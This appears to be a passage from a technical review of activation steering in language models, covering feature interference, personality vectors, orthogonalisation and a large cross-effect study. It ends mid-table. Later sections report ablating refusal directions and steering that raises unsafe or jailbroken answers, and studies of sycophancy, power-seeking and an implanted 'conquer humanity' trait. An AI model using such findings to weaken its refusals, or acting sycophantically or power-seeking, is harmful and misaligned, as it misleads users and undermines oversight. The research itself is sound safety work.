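Absorption also distorts the predictors. The dictionary entries for "dog" and "animal" never fire together, even though "dog" never occurs without "animal", so co-activation makes a strong positive correlation look negative. The cosine between the entries is 0.71, even though the network's own directions are orthogonal, so geometry would contain information about the correlation that the co-activation counts have lost. This may partly explain why geometry did better in Duan's study, though nobody has tested this. Absorption could also help explain why dictionary size matters, because a larger dictionary hedges less but has more specific entries that can absorb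 general ones.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, studied how overlap and co-activation combine in trained dictionaries. If d_i is the direction of feature i and z_i its strength, they define the effective interference between two features as

I_ij = (d_i·d_j) × P(both active) × (average of z_i z_j when both are active).

Two features with a cosine of 0.6 have no effective interference if they are never active together. If the strengths are the same, a pair with a cosine of 0.06 that is active together in 1% of texts has as much effective interference as a pair with a cosine of 0.6 that is active together in 0.1% of texts.

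They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from Pythia-160M. The most constrained kind used the same direction to read and write each feature, as a Hebbian memory does. Any overlap between the directions of active features then caused crosstalk in the readings, and training made the directions of features that often fired together nearly orthogonal. In the usual design, where the reading (encoder) and writing (decoder) directions can differ, the decoder directions of many of these pairs instead developed positive overlaps. Most of the crosstalk was still avoided because the encoder read each feature along a direction nearly orthogonal to the other features' decoder directions.

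Steering uses the target feature's decoder direction, which in a dictionary of the usual design often points partly towards the features that usually accompany the target. The dictionary's encoder would show little change in those features, but later layers of the language model might respond. Costa and Tolooshams trained the different versions of the dictionary on the same activations, so at least some of the overlap must depend on the dictionary's design and not only on the network. Their measure doesn't show whether a particular overlap comes from absorption or reflects the network's own geometry, and they didn't test steering.

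### Do networks correct small interference?

Even when two directions actually overlap in the network, later layers might remove a small disturbance before it affects anything. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that a network computing with many features in superposition needs such error correction to suppress small amounts of interference while still responding to real features.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six language models. They turned an early layer's activation vector towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured the change near the end of the network. Small turns had little effect, and the response grew quickly only beyond a certain point. Such a flat region, called an activation plateau, could simply mean that the network resists all small changes equally. The researchers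 therefore also turned the vector towards mixtures of two directions. If pushes of size s_1 and s_2 along the separate directions are just enough to leave the plateau, they modelled a mixed push with components a and b as leaving it when

(a/s_1)^p + (b/s_2)^p = 1.

When the network is equally sensitive to two directions and p = 2, a mixture of them needs the same total push as either direction alone. When p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push, so the network is more sensitive to the pure directions than to their mixtures.

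In Gemma-2-9B, the exponent p averaged 2.42 (median 2.30) for difference-of-means directions, such as gender or wealth, and 2.28 for common sparse autoencoder features. It was 2.03 for random directions and 2.05 for differences between randomly paired texts. For difference-of-means directions, p was also above 2 in the other five models, and in Gemma it fell steadily towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions towards random ones.

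The effect is modest. With p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs a push about 5% larger than a pure direction does. In a small artificial network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4, which means a push 12–15% larger. When the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones, p dropped to 2.3–2.6, so imperfect directions may hide a stronger effect in language models.

If this is error correction, small overlaps should matter less than their cosines suggest. An overlap of 0.1 contributes 0.1^2.3, or about 0.005, to the sum in the formula, compared with 0.01 for p = 2. Dense associative memories similarly reduce crosstalk by giving low overlaps less weight. A forecast based on cosines would then overestimate the harm from many small overlaps relative to a few large ones. But Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the total response, not the effect on any particular other feature. They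 also note that plateaus might come from general robustness, or from a mechanism that returns unusual activations to the normal range without treating feature directions specially.

Any correction would also make forecasts depend on steering strength. Duan's steering was weak. In the three models for which the paper lists it, the average divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after steering was at most 0.007. Steering meant to change behaviour is much stronger and may leave the plateau. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean were still more stable, but their advantage in spread was no longer significant.

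## Steering personality traits that tend to occur together

The simplest prediction is that steering one feature changes another in proportion to the cosine between their vectors. Personality traits are a convenient way to test this because writing about people tends to link some traits with others, such as calmness with reliability. Psychologists often describe personality using the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism).

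### Nervous and careless

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted ten vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each end of the five traits. Each vector is a difference of means between prompts that elicit the trait and prompts that suppress it. The researchers added the vectors at one layer and had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, rate the answers from 0 to 100.

They call the vectors approximately orthogonal, but some cosine similarities were large: 0.75 for calm and dependable, 0.64 for outgoing and careless, and 0.601 for nervous and careless. They attribute these to stereotypes and associations in the training text, though they didn't count how often the traits occur together. To look for side effects, they steered with the "nervous" vector and rated both nervousness and carelessness. The last row of the table shows the effect of the "careless" vector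 for comparison.

| Vector added | Trait rated | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous | Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Nervous | Careless | 1.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 | 18.2 |
| Careless | Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |

At a strength of 2, nervousness rose by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4, or 18% as much. Why 18% and not 60%?

The cosine predicts how far the nervous vector pushes the activations along the careless direction, not this ratio, which compares ratings of two different traits. If the two vectors are equally long, the nervous vector pushes 60% as far as the careless one. Using it at a strength of 2 is then equivalent to using the careless vector at 1.2, which should raise carelessness above 83.8. Carelessness reached only 18.2, so the forecast looks worse under this fairer comparison. A threshold in the model's response can't explain the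 gap, because the careless vector already works at a strength of 1. Unless the nervous vector is much shorter than the careless one, most of what they share must have little effect on carelessness.

Mixed training examples are the most likely source of this shared part. The prompts for both traits push an assistant away from its usual composure, so both vectors would include that change. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a steering vector can also contain a component that does almost nothing. Adding random orthogonal directions to vectors for formality, politeness and sentiment changed their effects by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. If the added direction is as long as the original vector, the new vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the original, yet its effect is almost identical.

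The overlap also did not predict the vectors' effects on a third behaviour. On AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, the unsteered model gave unsafe answers 25.3% of the time. The careless vector raised this to 29.1%, while the nervous vector lowered it to 21.1%.

Feng and colleagues also argue that outgoingness and compassion are causally independent. They kept the outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied the compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Extraversion rose by 1.9 points, but agreeableness was already near the top of the scale and rose by only 13.1. The side effect was about 15% of the main effect, close to the ratio for nervous and careless.

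The measured side effects added up when vectors were combined. At a strength of 1, the "inventive" vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the "nervous" vector raised it by 7.7. Adding both raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. Even when cosines fail to predict side effects, measuring each vector separately may therefore make it possible to predict the side effects of combining them.

### What orthogonalising removes

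If the overlap between two vectors causes a side effect, removing the overlap should prevent it. The usual procedure subtracts from one vector its projection onto the other:

v_A' = v_A − (v_A·v_B / |v_B|²) v_B.

Projecting one trait's vector out of another's is ablation applied to the steering vector instead of the activations. Repeating this for several traits is called Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation. The result depends on the order, because the first vector keeps its direction and each later one loses any component it shares with the earlier ones. A symmetric version removes this dependence by stacking the vectors as the rows of a matrix D and computing (DDᵀ)^(−1/2) D, which makes the vectors orthogonal while changing them as little as possible overall.

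Orthogonal vectors can still have a component in common. Suppose v_A = a + s and v_B = b + s, where a and b are specific to each trait, s is shared, and all three are orthogonal and of length one. The cosine between v_A and v_B is 0.5, and the projection gives

v_A' = a + 0.5s − 0.5b.

This vector is orthogonal to v_B but still contains half of s. If the model's B behaviour depends equally on b and s, the two contributions cancel and the side effect disappears. Steering A still strengthens B if that behaviour depends mainly on s, but weakens B if it depends mainly on b. With five traits that share s in this way, the symmetric version only reduces each unit vector's component along s from 0.71 to 0.41.

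Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested several versions of orthogonalisation on Big Five vectors in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B. They steered each trait up and down, interviewed the model with items from a personality questionnaire, and had GPT-4o-mini rate the answers from 1 to 5 on every trait. The table shows Llama's ratings when steered up minus its ratings when steered down, using the symmetric version, which made the cosines between the vectors effectively zero.

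| Steered trait | Openness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.90 | 3.00 | 2.70 | 1.90 | −3.00 |
| Extraversion | 1.88 | 3.00 | 1.25 | −0.38 | −2.50 |
| Agreeableness | 2.89 | 2.44 | 3.67 | 2.78 | −3.11 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.44 | −1.11 | 2.56 | 2.89 | −2.00 |
| Neuroticism | −1.38 | −1.63 | −3.13 | −2.50 | 3.25 |

Steering openness changed extraversion and neuroticism slightly more than openness itself. Each vector's largest side effect, averaged over the five traits, fell from 3.1 to 2.9 in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Ministral, while the intended effects stayed about the same. The answers were also less fluent than in the group's earlier study, *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), which had found that strict orthogonality substantially weakened the intended effects too.

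After Gram–Schmidt was applied in Llama, the vectors for conscientiousness and extraversion had the opposite of their intended effects. Bhandari and colleagues attribute this to the order of the projections, but their diagnostics show that at least one vector came out exactly reversed. Standard software can reverse a vector this way because a vector and its negative are equally orthogonal to the others, so the cause may have been a sign error.

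Most of the results in the table are consistent with a single shared component. Openness, agreeableness and extraversion usually rise together while neuroticism falls, which Bhandari and colleagues describe as movement along a "broader social axis". Either the vectors still contain this component after orthogonalisation, or later layers derive one trait from another. Overlap between the vectors can't explain the remaining effects.

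The size of these effects is less certain. Main effects of about 3 out of a possible 4 make a moderate reduction in interference hard to detect. The judge may also rate a pleasant answer highly on several traits. Each row seems to be based on only eight to ten answers, because its ratings are multiples of an eighth, a ninth or a tenth, and the denominator matches the number of questionnaire items for the steered trait.

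*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports better results with a different procedure. This procedure trains the Big Five vectors in sequence, so that each accounts for how the previous ones shift the activations. The vectors were nearly orthogonal, and the paper reports independent control of several traits. How researchers obtain orthogonal vectors may matter more than the orthogonality itself.

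### Links created by training documents

These personality experiments did not control which traits occurred together in the training data, but Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) did in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented three characters, each with two behaviours, and trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,000 documents about each character, mixed with ordinary web text. After training, the model still did not show these behaviours by default.

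They then extracted a steering vector for one of the behaviours and added it to the trained model. Steering produced the targeted behaviour in up to 100% of answers, but it also produced the other behaviour. To test whether overlap between the two directions was responsible, they projected the second behaviour's direction out of the steering vector and steered again. The table gives the highest rate of the untargeted behaviour across the layers and steering strengths they tried.

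| Targeted behaviour | Untargeted behaviour | Original vector | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferring owls | Preferring acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Interest in quantum mechanics | Wanting to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Explaining science like a rubber duck | Discouraging friendships | 70% | 60% |

The projection made little difference. Each percentage probably comes from ten answers, so a 10-point change would be one answer. The rates are also the highest found in a search, and the untargeted behaviour appeared only at some layers and strengths. But steering did not produce the untargeted behaviours in a model that had not been given the documents, so the documents must have created the link.

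Later computation is the best explanation. The model learned that a character who loves owls also loves acacias, and strengthening one preference apparently leads it to behave like that character. Instructing the trained model to show the first behaviour, without any steering vector, brought out the second in 45–56% of answers. The steering vector may also contain a component for the character, like s in the earlier example, which the projection would only partly remove, but the later layers would still have to turn that component into a preference for acacias.

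Hahm and colleagues found that links can also form indirectly. They added documents that paired the second behaviour with a third. Fine-tuning the model on the first behaviour then produced the third in 64–100% of answers, although no document described the two together. Counting how often each pair of behaviours occurs together would have missed this link. However, the documents state outright that each character has both of the paired behaviours, which is a much stronger link than a tendency for two traits to appear in the same texts.

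### Warm without being sycophantic

Orthogonalising has been more useful for steering two traits at once. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, write the part of the activations that lies in the space of two steering vectors as

z_A v_A + z_B v_B,

then set z_A and z_B to the desired values and leave everything else unchanged. These coefficients are the decorrelated readings of the projection rule, now applied to steering vectors instead of stored patterns. Setting one coefficient doesn't change the other, even if the vectors overlap.

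One experiment in Llama 2 7B tested pairs of traits such as seeking power and coordinating with other AIs, whose steering vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.87. For each pair, it measured how much the score for one trait varied as the steering strength for the other changed. Across the strongly correlated pairs, this variation averaged 1.51 with ordinary vector addition and 0.83 with the proposed method.

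Most of the improvement seems to come from setting the coefficients to fixed values instead of adding to them. Only adding to z_A and z_B changes the activations in the same way as ordinary steering. The variation also fell from 0.57 to 0.22 even for wealth-seeking and short-sightedness, whose vectors were already almost orthogonal. Setting correlated traits one after the other without orthogonalising gave a variation of 0.98 for the first trait and 0.36 for the second, because the second step partly undid the first. Orthogonalising gave 0.83 regardless of order, so it spread the interference more evenly but didn't lower the average. In Qwen3-8B, the method gave a wider range of control than ordinary addition when the second trait was turned down, but a narrower one when it was turned up.

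Warmth and sycophancy (agreeing with users whether or not they are right) were the pair with the most obvious practical use. A model used for therapy, for example, should be warm without endorsing whatever a patient wants to do. The table shows how often the model preferred the answer that matched each trait.

| Steering | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 61.5% |
| Less sycophancy | 46.0% | 26.5% |
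| More warmth | 84.5% | 66.0% |
| Both, ordinary addition | 51.5% | 30.0% |
| Both, orthogonal coordinates | 51.5% | 43.0% |

Reducing sycophancy removed more than half of the model's warmth. Using orthogonal coordinates recovered some of it, but the model remained much colder than before steering. Ogasawara and colleagues plotted their training examples along the two directions and found almost none in the quadrant for warm but unsycophantic answers. Steering towards that quadrant therefore means moving to activations that the examples hardly cover. The researchers suspect that some examples meant to display only one trait display both.

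The details also suggest that some examples mix the two traits, particularly in the sycophancy data. The researchers wrote the warmth examples so that warm and cold answers to a question had the same substance. An automated review of 503 sets of answers where the correct reply contradicted the user found none that endorsed the user's belief, however warm the wording. The sycophancy questions came from an older collection that wasn't designed to keep warmth constant. If the sycophancy vector contains some warmth, this would explain why reducing sycophancy makes the model colder, and why warm disagreement doesn't appear in the expected quadrant. A set of sycophancy examples with cold agreement and warm disagreement would test this. The lack of a side effect in the other direction is weaker evidence, because sycophancy was already at 85% and had little room to rise.

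### Concise and expert

Two traits can also be linked through answer length. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, asked three language models to answer in each of 12 styles and had one of the three, Qwen3-8B, compare the results with neutral answers. It rated answers written to be concise as more expert than the neutral ones in only 25.6% of comparisons, and as more helpful in 23.2%. "Efficient" answers were also short but were rated more expert in 37.8% of comparisons and more helpful in 33.8%.

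An instruction produced this side effect, so an impure steering vector can't be its cause. The effect most likely arises as the model writes, because a shorter answer has less room for the details and qualifications that make an answer look expert. When the researchers asked for expertise, the answers were usually longer than neutral ones. Comparing concise and neutral answers of equal length would show how much of the effect length doesn't explain.

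Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, found that the vectors for "concise" and "expert" point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.45 at layer 14 of Llama-3.2-3B. Adding both vectors at equal magnitude gives each style only 55% of the intended push along its own direction, because the other vector cancels the rest. But the negative cosine could also come from the text length of the examples. If the concise examples are short and the expert ones long, the two vectors include a text-length component with opposite signs, even if the model represents brevity and expertise separately.

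Cho and colleagues tried to restore expertise in Llama-3-8B by adding an "expert" vector while still asking for concise answers. The table shows how often the answers beat neutral ones on each style.

| Method | More concise | More expert |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for concise | 81.2% | 28.1% |
| Ask for expert | 47.9% | 70.9% |
| Ask for both | 48.2% | 70.9% |
| Ask for concise and add the expert vector | 36.7% | 66.0% |

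Asking for both expertise and conciseness gave almost the same result as asking only for expertise, and steering made the answers less concise than neutral ones. Other pairs were easier to combine. Asking for curiosity made the model seem less empathetic, but adding an "empathetic" vector raised empathy from 43.8% to 82.0% and curiosity from 82.2% to 94.0%.

### Resisting pressure and accepting evidence

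A model that gives in too easily when users disagree should become firmer but still correct its mistakes. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviours in four language models. They challenged a model's correct answers without giving evidence, and when it answered wrongly, they gave it a note supporting the right answer.

Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones when given evidence, averaged over four sets of questions. Training it to resist pressure on a set of fact-checking questions made it 32.9 points less likely to abandon correct answers, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct wrong ones. Across all the models and question sets, this training improved resistance to pressure in 12 of 16 cases, and in nine of those it also made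 the model worse at correcting its answers when given evidence. Training can also improve both behaviors. On questions about little-known people and things, Llama-3.1-8B became 41.9 points less likely to give in and 9.6 points more likely to accept evidence.

To find the cause, the researchers calculated how pressure and evidence each shift the model's activations relative to the first turn, before any feedback. The cosine similarity between the two average shifts ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across the models and question sets. On one question set, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons most responsible for giving in to pressure were also among the 50 most responsible for updating on evidence, depending on the model.

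Both shifts come from comparing a conversation that has a second message with one that doesn't, so both include the model's response to receiving any reply. This is another mixed difference of means, and it may inflate the cosine similarity between them. This overlap can't explain why training impaired updating, because the training used no steering vectors. Shared computation is a better explanation. In both situations the model has to reconsider an answer after feedback, and the easiest way to stop it from giving in may be to make it reconsider less often.

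Orthogonalising the pressure and evidence directions helped only a little. Ma and colleagues tested 36 steering settings on one set of questions. They called a setting selective if the model gave in no more often and used evidence better, both when it came as a reference note and when it came as the user's own claim. Orthogonalising raised the number of selective settings from five to ten, but between four and nine would pass if steering moved each score up or down at random, depending on how closely the two evidence scores moved together. The best setting for Gemma used the original directions. It reduced giving in by 10.3 points and improved the two evidence scores by 6.2 and 9.9 points. A neutral second message, such as "Please answer again", would provide a better baseline for both directions and make it possible to measure how much of their overlap is specific to pressure and evidence.

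## Measuring how steering each of 67 behaviours changes the others

In August 2026, Ong and colleagues published a much broader search for side effects than the experiments on pairs of traits. They steered 67 behaviours one at a time, measured how steering each one changed all the others, and used the results to compare several ways of predicting side effects.

### The cross-effect matrix

The 67 behaviours are ones AI assistants can show, such as thoroughness, empathy, using analogies, writing unit tests and refusing risky requests. The researchers steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They computed each steering vector as a difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. They added the vector at every token, at a single layer near the middle of the network.

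A side effect can appear only on prompts that allow for it. A request for a story, for example, reveals little about how a model handles dangerous questions. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts: ambiguous requests (such as "Book me a flight."), coding tasks, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset users, creative writing and borderline harmful requests.

For each vector, they looked for the widest range of positive and negative strengths at which the text remained coherent. They then chose five strengths in that range and sampled four answers to each prompt at each strength, or about 128,000 answers per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on all 67 behaviours, using a scale from 1 to 4 for all but three of them. Each score was an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Gemma-4-31B assigned to each, so it could be a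 fraction such as 2.3.

For each prompt, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores for behaviour j as the strength of vector i increased. The average slope over the 96 prompts is the matrix entry M_ij. Multiplying it by the width w_i of the vector's range gives the side effect in rating points:

Δ_ij = w_i M_ij.

If a score rises by 10 points per unit of strength and the range is 0.04 wide, the side effect is 0.4 points. Each row of the matrix is a steered behaviour, and each column is a measured behaviour. Only 52, 52 and 47 of the vectors in the three models reliably changed the behaviour they were meant to steer in the right direction, so the main results use only the rows for those vectors, but all 67 columns.

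After correction for the number of tests, 33% of the behaviour pairs in Gemma-3-4B and about 50% in the other two models showed a significant side effect. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, the vector for clear policy explanations raised initiative by 1.09 points and made advertising copy 0.89 points less punchy. In a small control experiment, random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

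The measurements were also fairly repeatable. When Ong and colleagues built the matrix separately from two halves of the prompts, the two versions had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. On a subset of answers, scores from a second judge from another model family had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. The judge's agreement with people is less certain. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 important behaviours, starting from ratings drafted by a language model but without seeing the judge's scores. Only four behaviours (detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies) reached the agreed threshold, a rank correlation of 0.70. For the other 11, the matrix reflects a language model's ratings, which may differ from a person's.

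### Elaboration against terseness

A single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. In this pattern, every steered behaviour has the same profile of side effects, multiplied by a different amount:

M_ij ≈ a_i b_j.

The profile b has positive values for initiative, giving examples and explaining step by step, and negative values for punchiness and minimal answers. Vectors with very different names therefore shared the effect of changing how much the model elaborated.

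The amount a_i had a correlation of 0.93 or 0.94 with how much a vector lengthened the answers. The leading pattern still explained 71–76% of the variance after the researchers adjusted the ratings for length, so the judge wasn't simply giving long answers higher ratings.

Elaboration explained less than half of the effect in 43–50% of the significant pairs. It also accounted for less than half of the effects on four core safety behaviours in the Gemma models, but about 60% in Qwen.

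### Correlations in unsteered answers

Ong and colleagues also had the judge rate between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered answers from each model, and calculated the correlations between ratings of the 67 behaviours. The leading pattern in these ratings explained only 8.6–10% of the variance.

The comparison with 64% is a little unfair, because the steering figure gives more weight to behaviours whose scores move a lot. When all behaviours have equal weight, the steering effects have the equivalent of about five independent patterns, compared with about 30 for the unsteered ratings. The unsteered ratings also contain more random variation, which adds patterns, because they are ratings of single answers, while the steering effects are averaged over 96 prompts. But noise is unlikely to explain why the leading patterns in the two sets of data were so different. Their rank correlations across the 67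 behaviours were only 0.05, 0.27 and 0.19 in the three models.

So steering moved many behaviours together that vary almost independently in ordinary answers. Predicting the side effects from the ordinary correlations would have suggested many weak links and missed the strong one common to many behaviours. Ong and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on 26 of the vectors in Gemma-3-4B, using the similarity between two behaviours' ratings in unsteered text. It explained none of the variance for behaviours left out of the fit (R² = −0.014).

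Mixed steering vectors could produce this gap. Prompts that ask for thoroughness, initiative or clear explanations all ask for more work than prompts that suppress these behaviours. The difference of means would then include a shared "say more" component, even if the behaviours are nearly uncorrelated in ordinary answers. The researchers did not test this by matching the contrast prompts for how much writing they ask for. They also didn't measure how often the behaviours occur together in the training data, so correlations there could still be a good guide to steering's side effects, even though correlations in the models' own answers are not.

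### Side effects with opposite signs

In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This is plausible because a thorough answer may describe its own limits, and an answer full of doubts may cover less of the subject.

Symmetric measures such as correlation, cosine similarity and similarity of meaning give the same prediction for the effect of steering behaviour A on behaviour B as for the effect of steering B on A. When the true effects have opposite signs, one of those predictions is wrong.

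Conditional probabilities can suggest that one side effect will be larger than the other, but they can't predict that the two will have opposite signs, because if A makes B more likely than usual, B must also make A more likely than usual.

Among the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs (39, 95 and 53 pairs in the three models). These pairs were not limited to the weakest effects. A stricter test of both effects together confirmed 174 of the 182 pairs that had enough data. When the researchers split the prompts at random, both effects in a pair kept their signs across the two halves at least 95% of the time.

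A symmetric measure could still get one effect right in every opposite-sign pair and both right in all the others, for an accuracy of 87–91% on these pairs. Asymmetry therefore prevents cosine from being perfect but explains only part of its poor performance.

### How badly cosine performs

Ong and colleagues fitted a line that predicts each side effect from the cosine between the two steering vectors, then tested it on behaviours left out of the fit. The line explained 6% of the variance in side effects for Gemma-3-4B, 1% for Gemma-3-12B and 19% for Qwen. Whitening the vectors first raised the Gemma figures to 21% and 23% but lowered Qwen's. Whether whitening helps therefore depends on the model, and nobody could know whether to use it without first measuring the side effects.

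Even these results came mostly from a component the vectors shared. Removing it from the best version for each model left at most 3%. But removing it from the unwhitened vectors in Gemma-3-12B raised the figure from 1% to 23%, so the shared component had been obscuring a relationship in that model.

A common safety check compares a steering vector with the direction for refusal, on the assumption that a vector with low similarity won't change refusal. If the check worked, vectors more similar to the refusal direction should increase refusal more. Across about 50 vectors per model, the correlations between similarity and the change in refusal were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The confidence intervals include zero but exclude correlations above 0.19.

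*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. In five of six models, a vector's similarity to refusal explained at least 85% of the variance in how much steering changed the success of a simple jailbreak. Li and colleagues seem to have used only about nine vectors per model, and they measured resistance to attacks, whereas Ong and colleagues rated how strictly the model refused. When Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from their vectors, the changes in attack success shrank by only 11–25% on average, so in their data similarity to refusal seems to predict these changes well but cause only a small part of them.

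Whether steering appears to make a model safer or less safe can depend on the test. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) added a sycophancy vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. As they increased the vector's strength in Qwen2.5-14B, one harmfulness score fell from 67% to 61%, while compliance with unsafe requests on another test rose from 42% to 59%. In all three of their models, results on at least two safety tests moved in opposite directions. A forecast about "safety" therefore needs to specify the test, although each of these results comes from a single run.

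### Following the vector through the network

Ong and colleagues developed a forecast that treats the steered behaviour and the affected behaviour differently. It uses only unsteered answers, and has three steps:

1. Train a linear probe r_j for every behaviour j. It predicts the judge's rating from the activations at a layer four or five layers after the steering. The probe only has to recognise the behaviour, so this also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector.
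2. Fit a propagation map W, a matrix that predicts the activations at this later layer from those at the steering layer. W estimates what the layers in between will do to a change in the activations.
3. Pass the steering vector v_i through the map and read the result with the probe. The predicted side effect is ⟨Wv_i, r_j⟩, the inner product of the two.

This approximates the earlier gradient formula by using one fixed direction, Wᵀr_j, in place of a gradient that can vary between inputs.

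A small example shows how the score can have opposite signs. Suppose the layers in between change nothing, so that W leaves every vector as it is. Let the vector for thoroughness be (1, 0) and its probe (1, 1), and let the vector for disclosing uncertainty be (0.6, −0.8) and its probe (0.5, −0.5). Each vector strengthens its own behaviour. Adding the thoroughness vector changes disclosure by +0.5, and adding the disclosure vector changes thoroughness by

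0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

The cosine between the two vectors is 0.6 in both cases. Opposite signs therefore don't prove that later layers compute one behaviour from the other. They can also arise because the direction that strengthens a behaviour differs from the direction along which the network reads it.

The map is fitted by regression on ordinary activations, so if two directions always vary together in unsteered text, the regression can't separate their effects on the later layer. This is a weakness when features are correlated, because steering may move only one of them. The method penalises large weights in W to make the estimates more stable. The penalty that gave the best forecasts of steering's effects was stronger than the one that best reconstructed ordinary activations in the later layer.

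### What the forecast gets right

The researchers tested the forecast on behaviours whose side effects they had held out. In one test they left out a steered behaviour and predicted its row, and in the other they left out a measured behaviour and predicted its column. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects for the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could detect reliably.

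| Method | Gemma-3-4B, row | Gemma-3-4B, column | Gemma-3-12B, row | Gemma-3-12B, column | Qwen2.5-7B, row | Qwen2.5-7B, column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
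| Probe on the real change in activations | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The full forecast achieved correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, significantly better than ordinary cosine in five of the six tests and significantly better than whitened cosine in four. All these correlations are far below the limit set by noise. When the researchers included all 67 measured behaviours, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

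The new forecast did better on the direction of the effects it predicted to be strongest. Among the top tenth of its predictions, 68%, 78% and 71% had the right sign in the three models, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ordinary cosine got 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth right, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. The new forecast has clearer advantages in ranking whole profiles and in covering behaviours without a working steering vector. Its top tenth included only 18–23% of the largest side effects, so using it alone to decide what to test would miss most of them.

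The probes are the main limit on predicting side effects. Applying them to the real change in activations after steering, instead of the change predicted by the map, improved the results little or not at all. When the researchers refitted the probes to measured side effects, the rank correlation for a new steered behaviour rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations therefore contained much more information about the side effects than the original probes extracted. A probe for thoroughness, for example, if trained on ordinary answers, can rely on anything that usually accompanies thoroughness, and may give a wrong reading when steering breaks that association.

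Copying the side effects of the most similar behaviour also worked better than the forecast in most tests, although it requires steering other behaviours first. In the row tests, the most similar behaviour is the one whose steering vector has the highest cosine with the new vector. Cosine is therefore more useful for finding vectors with similar side effects than for predicting whether steering one behaviour will change another. This makes sense if the network is roughly linear, because steering with similar vectors then has similar effects.

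The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was affected than on which was steered. The affected behaviour explained 45%, 34% and 49% of the variance in size in the three models, while the steered behaviour explained only 8%, 15% and 5%. If a tester checked the five behaviours with the highest average sensitivity to other vectors, 42–54% of the effects measured would be in the largest tenth, compared with 25–34% for the five behaviours that the forecast ranked highest. A standard list of sensitive behaviours would therefore be a good starting point for testing any vector, and the forecast would add information about the direction of each change.

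The length of the propagated vector, |Wv_i|, can be calculated without steering and predicts a vector's average side effect, with rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. Vectors with stronger effects also tended to make the model's output incoherent sooner, so the researchers had used them at lower strengths. Controlling for strength reduced the correlations to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first was no longer significant.

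### Ablating refusal for different kinds of request

Deleting directions can also have very unequal side effects. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) studied six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their main experiments concern refusals of five kinds of request: harmful, copyright-infringing, deceptive, sexual and against a platform's policies. For each kind, they measured how the model's activations differed between instructions to comply and instructions to follow safety policies strictly. They represented each kind by the plane containing the two directions along which those differences varied most, instead of by a single direction.

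They then projected each plane out of the activations and measured how the model's preference for refusing changed, in units of log-probability. The table shows the results for one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Negative numbers mean less refusal.

| Ablated plane | Harmful | Copyright | Deceptive | Sexual | Against policy |
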